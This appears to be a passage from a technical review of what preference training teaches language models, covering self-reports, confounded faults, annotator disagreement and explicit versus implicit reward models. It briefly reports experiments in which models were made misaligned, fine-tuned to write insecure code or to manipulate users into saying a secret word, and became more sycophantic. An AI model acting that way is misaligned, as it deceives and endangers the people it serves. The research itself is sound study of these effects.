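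*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It found that response length largely explained why a handful of good examples appeared to reverse misalignment almost at once. Such a fast reversal is what one might expect if training had flipped the value of a single concept. After the researchers evened out the lengths while preserving the meaning, they could again push the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

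### Learning hidden weights from choices

The best evidence for the second view comes from an experiment in which researchers knew the exact reasons for each choice because they had generated them at random. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 decision-makers who each made one kind of decision, such as Macbeth, who always chose between condos. His two options always differed on the same five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height. Each decision-maker had a hidden weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes and chose the option with the higher weighted sum. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so common sense could not predict his preferences.

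The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each decision-maker, or 5,000 in all. The weights never appeared in the training data. The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each decision-maker and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models were applying. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models could not see their earlier choices, so they could not work out the weights from them.

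| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights and weights applied in new choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights applied and weights reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights applied and reports by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights applied and weights reported, after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row is the most important evidence on whether a model can recover reasons. From a few dozen unexplained choices, the models learned approximately how much each of five attributes counted. A model that had learned only an overall impression of quality could not have done this. The reports were less accurate. Their correlation of 0.54 with the weights that GPT-4o applied accounts for about 29% of the variation in those weights.

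For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues gave the models the correct weights for half the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. They then tested the models on 100 new decision-makers for whom the models had received no preference training. For this new group, the correlation between the weights the models applied and the weights they reported rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. So the models became better at reporting preferences that the researchers had not instilled, but this improvement came from examples that stated the weights, not from choices alone.

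The fine-tuning used imitation of choices rather than DPO. Each prompt showed both options, and the model learned to produce the letter A or B. The two methods are similar in this case. If a model gives almost no probability to anything except A and B, its probability of answering A is the logistic function of the difference between its internal scores for the two letters. Training it to produce the recorded letter then minimises the same kind of loss as fitting a reward model to pairs. In both cases the label is binary and contains no reason.

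The data differ far more. Each decision-maker applied one consistent rule to five attributes, and the prompt named every attribute and gave its value. Human annotators reject one response for a false claim and the next for a sneering tone, and they disagree with one another. Nobody lists the properties that might have mattered. The experiment also tested only choices between supplied options. The puzzle experiment by Razin and colleagues showed that a model may reliably pick the better response without being able to produce it.

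### Whether a self-report counts as knowing a reason

Plunkett and colleagues built on *Tell me about yourself* (2025), in which Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles. They found that the models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking, an ability called behavioural self-awareness. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff similarly found that GPT-4.1 rated itself as more harmful after training that made it misaligned than after later training that reversed the change.

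A model can describe its choices accurately without inspecting its reasons for them. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could do this by silently working out its answer and then describing it. They also leave open whether their own models introspected, since training on choices may have made the models tend to report the matching weights as a side effect.

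Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, show that a small change to a model can produce such reports. They fine-tuned models to take risky gambles, to write insecure code, or to manoeuvre a user into saying a secret word. They used a rank-1 adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the output of a single layer. The models gave self-aware answers to 100% of the questions about risk, 85% of those about code, and 66% and 56% of those about two secret words. With a much larger adapter spread over all layers, the figures were 100%, 82%, 72% and 68%.

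Bozoukov and colleagues then replaced the adapter with a steering vector, which is added unchanged to the model's activations for every input. The best vectors matched or exceeded the rank-1 adapter in every setting.

This fits the idea of attaching a value to an existing concept, since a single vector could hardly teach a model what risk is. But it amounts to rather little knowledge of a reason. A constant push towards risk could make the model both choose risky gambles and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, without the answer depending on the choices. To name the reason for a rejection, a model also has to say that one response lost for an invented citation and another for a sneer. A constant vector is the same for both responses, so the rest of the model would have to tell them apart.

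The vectors for risky gambles and insecure code were nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. A vector from one domain also had little effect in the other, where only 10% to 22% of answers were self-aware. Bozoukov and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each domain, so these results do not establish separation, the third meaning of "learning why". One model trained on a mixture of faults might not keep them apart.

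A model can also follow a rule and become worse at stating it. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned by imitating recipes with those ingredients replaced. Another learned through a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. It was rewarded for leaving out the banned ingredients, without being given the rule.

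| | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that avoid all five ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Banned ingredients named as avoided, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Answers that say a chef would use at least one of them | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The last row shows that the models had largely stopped mentioning the ingredients, whoever was cooking. This indicates that they had not learned the rule "I do not cook with butter", because a model with that rule could still say that a chef would use butter. The effect was strongest with the reward, which is closer to preference training than imitation is. Adding 20 examples in which the model stated its rule did not restore its ability to list the ingredients. More targeted training may work better. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) found that DPO on pairs of accurate and inaccurate self-reports made a 70-billion-parameter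 model better at describing learned behaviours, although that method supplies the correct description as the chosen response.

Agarwal tested one small model on one kind of task, so the contrast with GPT-4o may partly reflect model size. Plunkett and colleagues also gave the model the five attributes and asked for a number for each, whereas Agarwal asked the model to produce the list itself. When Agarwal asked a model only which ingredients it would use, its answers predicted its own recipes with 87.8% accuracy, against 77.4% for always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient. Models may therefore be much better at rating a suggested reason than at finding it unprompted, and a person who asks why a response lost usually has no list of possible reasons to give the model.

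## The case that reasons are learned only when the pairs single them out

A model could learn how Macbeth weighed floor area against ceiling height because the two did not always rise and fall together. If larger condos had always had higher ceilings, in fixed proportion, no number of choices would have separated the two weights. On the third view, the same is true of failure types. What a model can learn about why responses lost depends on how developers build the pairs, and a binary label is enough if the pairs separate the failure types. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, similarly argues that the source of the rejected responses determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. They may come from the same model as the chosen ones, an earlier version of it, an adversarial generator or people.

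### Two faults that always occur together

Suppose every pair in a dataset compares a clean response with one that both invents a citation and sneers at the user, and annotators choose the clean response 88% of the time. Let a be the reward a response loses for the invented citation and b the reward it loses for the sneer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the clean response wins with probability σ(a + b), so the labels determine that a + b is about 2 but not how that total is divided between a and b.

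| Penalties (a, b) | Clean response beats one with both faults | Clean response beats one with the citation only | Clean response beats one with the sneer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

All three models fit the training data equally well and would do equally well on held-out pairs from the same source. They differ only when a fault occurs alone, which is the test of isolation.

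Adding pairs in which the rejected response has an invented citation but no sneer would separate the two penalties. If annotators prefer the clean response in these pairs 73% of the time, then a is about 1, and b must also be about 1. The new labels are still binary and include no written reasons. Pairs in which one response has the invented citation and the other has the sneer would also work, because their labels depend on a − b. In general, if each pair is a vector of feature differences, the data can determine every penalty only if there are as many linearly independent vectors as penalties.

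This assumes that the penalties for separate faults can be added together. If a sneer is worse in a response that is also wrong, only pairs that include a response with both faults can reveal the extra penalty. Ten faults can occur in 1,023 combinations, so nobody could cover every interaction.

A single label carries at most one bit of information, and only about half a bit when annotators choose one side 88% of the time. Identifying one of four equally common failure types takes two bits, so one label can't identify the reason for a rejection, which is part of the argument for collecting rationales. But a dataset has many labels. Ten thousand labels on the bundled pairs would determine a + b to within about 0.06 but give no information about a − b. If 100 of them came instead from pairs that isolate the citation, those 100 would determine a to within about 0.44, enough to rule out the first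 two rows of the table.

When the data don't determine the penalty on each fault, the penalties depend on the model's starting point. Suppose a model has fixed features and starts with no penalty on either fault. If it represents both faults equally strongly, each update raises both penalties by the same amount, and training ends with a penalty of 1 on each. If it represents sneers twice as strongly as invented citations, the penalty on sneers grows four times as fast, because the strength of a feature affects both the size of the update and the effect of the resulting weight. Training then ends with a penalty of 0.4 on the citation and 1.6 on the sneer. The model prefers a clean response to one with only a sneer 83% of the time, but to one with only an invented citation just 60% of the time. The fault that the model represents more strongly therefore gets most of the penalty, regardless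 of which fault the annotators cared about.

Something similar happens with real reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were almost equally accurate on data like their training data but diverged on other data. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, their picks differed more than half the time.

### Faults that usually occur together

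In real data, faults overlap only partly. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) tested the effect of this overlap on UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores each response from 0 to 5 on truthfulness and on following the instruction. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction score, and marked the response with the higher reward as chosen. Their reward models were small networks that took Llama-3-8B's fixed representations of the texts as input. The models trained on 15,000 pairs at a time and never received the scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how strongly the difference in truthfulness between paired responses correlated with the difference in instruction-following.

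| Correlation in training | Accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation | Accuracy on pairs where the two qualities conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Both qualities are real reasons to prefer a response, so this experiment is closer to the example of the citation and the sneer than the experiments on length or hotel lobbies. Accuracy barely changed on familiar pairs but fell by 6.7 points on conflicting pairs. The correlation between the two qualities is 0.63 across UltraFeedback, so in an ordinary dataset it is easily high enough for this to matter.

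Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that this is a statistical problem, and that unlimited data would identify both weights even at a correlation of 0.9. If the score differences are normally distributed, the qualities conflict in a share ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π of pairs, where ρ is the correlation. That is half of all pairs at ρ = 0 and 14% at ρ = 0.9. Even 14% of 15,000 pairs is more than 2,000, which would be plenty for estimating two weights if the models received the two scores. But the models also had to find the qualities in the text, so pairs that single out a reason are not always enough for learning it.

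In the second experiment, the objectives overlapped completely with the types of prompt. Annotators for an Anthropic dataset had judged responses to one set of prompts for helpfulness and responses to another for harmlessness, and the reward models received a tag that identified the objective. When each objective appeared only with its own set of prompts in training, accuracy was just under 55% on new pairs that swapped them. Accuracy rose when the training data mixed objectives and prompts. Without that mixing, the training pairs never separated the objective from the type of prompt, so the models had little chance to learn what the tag meant.

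### Minimal revisions

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend generating pairs of responses that differ in a single factor. The DPO gradient suggests why this should help. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, each given the text before it. If two responses begin with the same words, the terms for those words are identical and cancel in ∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻). In the citation pair, the summary's terms cancel, leaving the choice between stopping and adding the reference. Words that the responses share after their first difference cancel only approximately, because they follow different text.

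*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. The correct program returns `max(xs)`, and a faulty one returns `max(0, max(xs))`, which fails when every number is negative. If the faulty program is the rejected response, both responses compute the maximum, so that feature cancels out and the update corrects only the unwanted zero. If the rejected response is unrelated text, the update reinforces computing the maximum and doesn't correct the zero.

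In 2024, before most of the work described here, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argued that ordinary pairs are underspecified because the two responses differ in many irrelevant ways. They took an answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the rejected response and had GPT-4-turbo revise it to produce the chosen one. The prompt asked GPT-4-turbo to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy everything that needed no correction. They compared these revisions with three other kinds of pair, all based on the same 32,000 prompts:

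- GPT-4-turbo judged two answers from Llama itself.
- The pair was an already judged one from UltraFeedback, with answers from other models.
- GPT-4-turbo wrote a new answer from scratch, which counted as better than Llama's.

They also changed the loss. Where DPO controls only the margin between the two responses, anchored preference optimisation (APO) specifies which way each probability should move. With r̂ as before, its two main versions are

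L_zero = −σ(r̂(y⁺)) + σ(r̂(y⁻))

L_down = σ(r̂(y⁺)) − σ(r̂(y⁺) − r̂(y⁻))

Neither L_zero nor L_down contains any information about what was wrong with the rejected response. L_zero makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable, which is appropriate when the chosen response is better than what the model would write. L_down lowers the probability of both, but lowers the rejected one's more, and suits a model that already writes better answers than the chosen ones.

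The next table shows the largest gain across 18 checkpoints, in percentage points, on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers. Word overlap is the share of tokens in a pair that appear in both responses.

| Pairs | Word overlap | DPO, June version | L_zero, June version | DPO, August version | L_zero, August version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal revisions | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
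| Llama's own answers, judged | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| Other models' answers, judged | 18% | +1.10 | +0.80 | +4.30 | +4.65 |
| Stronger model's new answer | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

The most informative comparison is between the first and last rows. GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen responses in both, so the revisions' advantage can't come from a better author. But with ordinary DPO, the revisions did no better than judged pairs of Llama's own answers, and on the June version they did much worse. The revisions produced the 7.65-point gain only when combined with the anchored loss.

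One possible explanation is the similarity of the two responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) cites controlled experiments by Pal and colleagues in which training on pairs of responses that differed by few edits made the chosen response less probable. It also finds that the similarity of the model's internal representations of the two responses predicts this effect better than the number of edits, which does not predict it in general.

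The revisions were also fairly large, averaging more than 1,100 character edits per pair. In the example D'Oosterlinck and colleagues print, GPT-4-turbo corrects a count of Paris restaurants from two to three but also adds a remark on the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". Every revision was meant to improve clarity, correctness and engagement together, so revising removed many irrelevant differences from the pairs but left the relevant ones mixed together. The results show that closer comparisons can improve a model, but they don't test whether it learned separate reasons.

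### Pairs built around one quality

More recent methods target one quality at a time. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to list the qualities that mattered for a question, then rewrite an answer to improve or worsen one of them. They also placed pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labelled them as ties. The reward models received only preferences and ties, never the name of the quality that had changed.

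Explicit reward models built on Gemma-2-9B reached 79.1% accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench with ordinary training and 85.5% with the added pairs. On the benchmark's safety questions, accuracy rose from 69.3% to about 84%. Some of this gain may come from selecting difficult examples, since the researchers kept the added pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about. The benchmark also doesn't show whether the models give each quality the right weight.

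Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, such edits let a model recover the weights on the real qualities even with many spurious features. The proof assumes that changing a quality never changes a spurious feature. Real rewrites break this assumption, because a clearer answer may also be longer. This probably explains why models trained on the edited pairs without the ties did worse than every version with ties. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) points to the same difficulty with length. When it added training pairs that penalised particular biases, the gap between reward models and human judgements fell by 22.8% for vagueness and 17.1% for jargon, but only 3.4% for length.

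Another approach is to select suitable pairs from a large pool. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, start with a criterion such as "cite primary sources" and collect 20 responses to each prompt. One automated judge scores the responses on the criterion, and another scores their overall quality without being told the criterion. For each pair, let Δ_A be the difference in the first score and Δ_B the difference in the second. The method favours pairs with a high value of

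Δ_A / max(Δ_A, Δ_B)

They then train with ordinary DPO, which never receives the criterion. With 20,000 such pairs, Qwen3-8B scored 86.3% on IFEval, a test of instruction following, against 84.5% with 35,000 human-labelled pairs. In creative writing it scored 74.5 against 59.0. The responses in the two datasets came from different sources, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of selection. In a separate comparison using a common pool, high-ratio pairs consistently outperformed low-ratio ones.

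The ratio measures isolation imperfectly, though. If a response scores four points higher both on citations and overall, the ratio is 1, even if the overall judge was responding only to its fluency. The method excludes pairs where other differences clearly dominate, but it can keep pairs where two qualities improve together.

Instructions with several requirements create a related problem. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) describes a chosen response that meets requirements A, B, C and D and a rejected one that meets D, E and F. The label is correct if each requirement counts equally, but it teaches the model that meeting E and F is bad. The paper's remedy is to reverse E and F in the prompt so that the chosen response meets every requirement. This removes the misleading part of the signal, but the responses still differ on five requirements, so the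 pair does not show how much each one matters.

A more direct test uses the same two responses twice. In *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one at Tencent, looked for responses that broke an instruction but would have been right for a slightly different prompt. For example, an answer with three bullet points is wrong if the user asked for two but right if the user asked for three. They kept the original pair and added a second one with the new prompt and swapped labels.

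Any feature that depends only on the response, such as its length or tone, differs in opposite directions in the two pairs, so its updates cancel at the start of training. Only the relation between response and prompt remains, and that is what "ignored the instruction" refers to. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with DPO on 1,443 ordinary pairs and 282 swapped ones. On held-out examples, accuracy under the new prompts rose from 6.8% to 62.3%, while accuracy under the original prompts held up. An accuracy of 6.8% is far below chance, which indicates that the model had preferred the corrected response even when the prompt asked for the other one.

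This is good evidence that the composition of the pairs can determine which rule a model learns, even when the loss and the type of label stay the same. But it covers one failure type, and mostly requirements that are easy to check, such as format and keywords. The same method wouldn't work for the citation pair, because there is hardly any legitimate prompt for which an invented article is the right answer.

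### The benefits of large contrasts

Some evidence from developers seems to conflict with the advice to keep pairs similar. The *Olmo 3* technical report (2025) calls high contrast between responses critical for improvement with DPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, and that high contrast helps largely because the chosen responses are then better.

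But two responses can differ greatly in quality and little in anything else. *DCRM* (2025) proposes a measure that rates a pair highly if a reward model gives the responses very different scores while their wording and probabilities are close. Good benchmark performance also doesn't show that a model has learned reasons. Training Olmo on pairs of responses from a large and a small Qwen model improved its general abilities, but Blank and colleagues found that it also made Olmo more sycophantic.

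*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) sampled answers to maths problems from one model and trained Nemotron-8B with DPO on pairs covering every combination of correct and incorrect answers.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | 57.26% |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | 57.09% |
| Correct | Correct | 56.72% |
| Incorrect | Correct | 56.63% |

Training on each of the four kinds of pair improved the original model, including the last kind, where the labels favoured the wrong answer. The obvious reason for rejecting an answer, that it is wrong, accounts for little of the improvement. A developer who saw only the first row might have concluded that the model had learned from the pairs to prefer correct answers.

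### When annotators disagree

So far the labels have reflected stable penalties, and the problem was to separate them. Labels can also hide what the annotators thought. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) study this problem with a theorem about the meaning of disagreement, not about failure types.

For a given pair, an annotator may prefer the first response (+1), prefer the second (−1), or have no strict preference (0). If the form forces a choice, an annotator with no preference flips a fair coin. Three quantities describe the population:

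- μ is the average preference, between −1 and 1.
- τ is persistent disagreement, the variance between annotators in their own average answers.
- α is the share of answers that express no strict preference.

With anonymous binary labels, the first response wins with probability (1 + μ)/2. This fixes μ and nothing else. The theorem states that the same labels are compatible with every combination of τ and α for which

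α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

Suppose the labels split evenly, so that μ = 0. Three very different populations could have produced them:

| Population | τ | α | Same annotator asked twice | Annotators allowed to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference, but it varies at random | 0 | 0 | Contradicts the first answer half the time | Nobody abstains |
| Half always prefer one response, half the other | 1 | 0 | Always repeats the first answer | Nobody abstains |
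| Nobody has a preference, and the form forces a choice | 0 | 1 | Contradicts the first answer half the time | Everyone abstains |

More labels of the same kind can't distinguish these populations. Asking the same people twice reveals τ, and letting them abstain reveals α, so identifying all three quantities requires both changes. Saravanan and colleagues confirm the results on synthetic data. They don't claim that lasting disagreement always reflects different values, since people may read the task differently.

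Lopsided labels reduce the ambiguity but don't remove it. In the example of the citation and the sneer, 88% of annotators chose the clean response. Perhaps every annotator chooses it 88% of the time. Perhaps 88% always prefer it and 12% always prefer the faulty one. Or perhaps 76% always prefer it and the rest have no preference. A penalty of 2 fits all three possibilities equally well.

The same form of argument applies to failure types. When two explanations predict the same labels, collecting more of those labels cannot decide between them. The remedies differ, however. If faults occur together, ordinary binary labels are enough once developers collect pairs that separate them. To learn what a disagreement means, developers have to ask annotators for something other than a single forced choice.

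Even pairs that isolate a fault can mislead if annotators fail to notice it. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot separate what people value from what they pay attention to and what they choose by default. Suppose two answers differ only in whether the cited article exists, and no annotator looks it up. The labels will split evenly, and a model trained on them will learn no penalty for inventing sources, even if every annotator would have rejected the answer with the fake citation after checking.

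## Whether training acts on wording or on meaning

Suppose an annotator rejects the response in the citation pair after finding that the article it cites does not exist. Training on that label also changes the model's scores for many other responses. The first view predicts that the change spreads to responses with the same words, so the model may penalise genuine journal articles and fail to penalise an invented court case. The second view predicts that it spreads to responses with the same meaning, so the invented court case loses score too. The outcome depends partly on whether the reward model is explicit, computing its score from an internal representation, or implicit, computing it from the probability of the text.

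### How one update spreads

Razin and colleagues calculated how one training step on one pair changes the score of a different response. They simplified the algebra by freezing the model's internal representations and training only its final layer.

An explicit reward model multiplies its output layer by h(x,y), a vector that represents the prompt and response together. After a step on the pair (x, y⁺, y⁻), the score of a new response y′ to a prompt x′ changes by

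Δr(x′,y′) = η · w · h(x′,y′) · [ h(x,y⁺) − h(x,y⁻) ]

Here η is the learning rate, and w is again large when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. The words of y′ matter only through their effect on h. Suppose a model trains on a pair in which "yes" is preferred to "no", and its representation of "certainly" has a similarity of 0.8 to "yes" and 0.3 to "no". The score of "certainly" then rises in proportion to the difference, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, even though the word never appeared in training.

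For an implicit reward model, the calculation compares every token of the new response with every token of the two training responses. Each comparison contributes the similarity between the texts leading up to the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient:

ρ = 1[a = b] − p(a) − q(b) + Σᵥ p(v) q(v)

In this formula, a is the token in the new response and b is the token in the training response. The first term is 1 if a and b are the same token and 0 otherwise. The model's next-token probabilities are p at the position of b and q at the position of a. Comparisons with the chosen response add to the new response's score, and comparisons with the rejected one subtract from it.

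ρ is positive when the tokens match but can be negative when they differ, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are. This is because the probabilities at any position add up to one, so making one word more likely takes probability away from the alternatives.

A model with four possible one-word answers illustrates this. It trains on a preference for "yes" over "no". The last three columns of the table leave out a common factor.

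| Answer | Probability before the step | Effect of the chosen "yes" | Effect of the rejected "no" | Net change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | +0.36 | +0.24 | +0.60 |
| certainly | 0.3 | −0.44 | +0.04 | −0.40 |
| no | 0.1 | −0.24 | −1.16 | −1.40 |
| nope | 0.1 | −0.24 | −0.16 | −0.40 |

The step lowers the scores of "certainly" and "nope" by the same amount. The model therefore learns nothing about which of the two is better, even though "certainly" means the same as the chosen answer.

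*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* proposes dropping the log-softmax, which turns a model's raw token scores into log-probabilities. In the frozen model, this would remove every term of ρ except the first. "Certainly" would then stop losing score, but it wouldn't gain any.

### A theorem about unseen words

Razin and colleagues turn the pattern in the table into a theorem. It assumes that:

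- the internal representations stay frozen
- every training response is a single token
- both kinds of model are able to order all the training pairs correctly
- the learning rate is small enough

The test pairs also consist of single tokens, none of which appeared as a training response. Under these conditions, both models eventually order every training pair correctly. The implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 50% throughout training, however good its representations are. For the explicit model, the result depends on the direction in representation space that separates the chosen from the rejected training responses by the widest margin. The model eventually orders correctly every test pair that this direction orders correctly, and possibly others.

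The final layer of a language model holds one vector for each token, and a training step on "yes" over "no" changes only the vectors for those two tokens. Two unseen tokens start with equal rewards, so their rewards stay equal. The accuracy is 50% because its definition counts a tie as half correct.

Im and Li also proved a theorem about DPO with frozen representations, and found that it generalises well. Their result is compatible with this theorem because they tested new *prompts* with the same responses as in training. In the frozen model, DPO can apply a known answer to a new question about risk, but it cannot extend a preference to a new answer.

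The most consequential assumption is that the representation of the preceding text is frozen. In real training it changes too, which affects every token at once. *Unintentional Unalignment* analyses that case. Besides the chosen token, the tokens that gain are those whose vectors point in the same direction as the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. So "certainly" can still gain if its vector resembles the one for "yes" more than the one for "no".

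However, the same mechanism can push a model towards the opposite meaning, so a model can learn to rank every pair correctly and still move away from the reason for the ranking. "No" and "never" are both negative, and subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what they share. In an experiment with OLMo-1B, a small open model, DPO on a single prompt with "No" chosen over "Never" cut the average probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01. Variants of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained the most probability. In a more realistic test, DPO meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests lowered the model's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Filtering out pairs whose two responses had the most similar representations prevented this.

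### A test with eight sentences

Razin and colleagues tested their prediction on models in which every parameter could change. Their prompts came from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model can agree or disagree with. They wrote four sentences of agreement, which were always chosen, and four of disagreement, which were always rejected. After training, they tested the models on paraphrases.

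| | Agreement (chosen) | Disagreement (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | "A truthful reply is yes" | "Considering the statement, I say no" |
| Training | "In my view, the answer is yes" | "My judgement: no" |
| Paraphrase | "My response would be certainly" | "I lean toward nope" |

The other training sentences used "sure" instead of "yes" and "never" instead of "no", and the other paraphrases ended in "absolutely" and "not really". The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. On the original sentences, both kinds scored 100%, including on new prompts. On the paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit models scored 2.2% on the training prompts and 1.9% on new ones. Changing the learning rate or the constant β made no real difference.

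The explicit models succeeded because of pretraining. Before training any reward model, the researchers calculated the direction that best separated the training sentences. This direction correctly ordered every paraphrased pair in the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them in the base models. The models already represented agreement, so training only had to attach a value to it, as in the second view.

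The theorem predicts a score of 50% for the implicit models, the same as guessing, so their 2% needs a further explanation. The most likely one is the first word of each sentence. Half of the rejected training sentences begin with "My" and none of the chosen ones do, so training makes "My" a less probable opening. Both paraphrased agreements begin with "My", whereas both paraphrased disagreements begin with "I", which opens no training sentence. If this explanation is right, the models did rely on wording, but they scored near zero only because of how the paraphrases happened to begin. With the openings swapped, the same models might have scored close to 100%, still because of wording rather than meaning.

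The contrast between the explicit and implicit models matters more than the exact score, because both kinds had the same starting models, training pairs and loss. As with the citation and the sneer, the labels fit two rules equally well, one preferring agreement and the other preferring certain phrases. The explicit models generalised according to the first rule and the implicit models according to something like the second. So a binary label alone does not determine whether a model learns why a response was rejected. When the data fit both rules, the way the model computes its score can determine which one it learns.

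### The same comparison on ordinary data

Training on eight sentences represents real training poorly. The models trained on 80 prompts 50 times each, so they saw each sentence about a thousand times, and the phrases perfectly separated chosen from rejected responses. In ordinary preference data, the same fault appears in many wordings, and most words appear in both chosen and rejected responses.

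Razin and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of reward models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. A manual check of 40 paraphrases found only one that changed the meaning. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

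| Test pairs | Explicit, chat training | Implicit, chat training | Explicit, maths training | Implicit, maths training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
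| RewardBench, maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After chat training, the explicit models did better on all four versions of UltraFeedback. On the paraphrases, every explicit model did better than the implicit model built from the same language model. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models rely more on superficial cues in the tokens. They give the same explanation for the gap on the ordinary test set, since new responses from the same source also express familiar content in new words.

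The size of each drop supports this conclusion less well. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit models' by 6.7, so the gap between them hardly changed. Translation lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 9 to 11 points and the implicit models' by only about 3. A French response shares few words with an English one, so a model that depended on exact words should have lost the most accuracy there. Accuracy alone can't show whether the implicit models relied on properties that survive translation, such as length, layout and numbers, or had learned more of the meaning than the theory suggests.

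Under domain shift, where the subject changes as well as the wording, the implicit models matched or beat the explicit ones. After chat training, they averaged 72.0% on the three maths and code tests, against 62.1% for the explicit models. This fits poorly with the simple view that explicit models learn reasons and implicit models learn words, though Razin and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

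The two most striking maths figures in the table, 98.8% for explicit models after maths training and 73.7% for implicit models after chat training, could partly reflect a preference for a format. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a box, while the incorrect one always puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats in *reWordBench*, the accuracy of a leading reward model fell from over 95% to 73%. The code results are better evidence for the implicit models' advantage, and they show it after both kinds of training.

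### Evidence from other models and datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) had already found a smaller gap in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of reward model from three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The explicit model did better in 52% of comparisons on new pairs from the training source, and in over 90% on pairs from other datasets. Across five settings that differed from training, the implicit models' accuracy fell by an average of 3% and a maximum of 7%.

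Lin and colleagues also changed one thing at a time. In one test, they kept the prompts the same and changed which model wrote the responses. In another, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The explicit model did better in both tests. Lin and colleagues tested only chat, instruction following and summarisation, whereas the implicit models' success under domain shift came in maths and code, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

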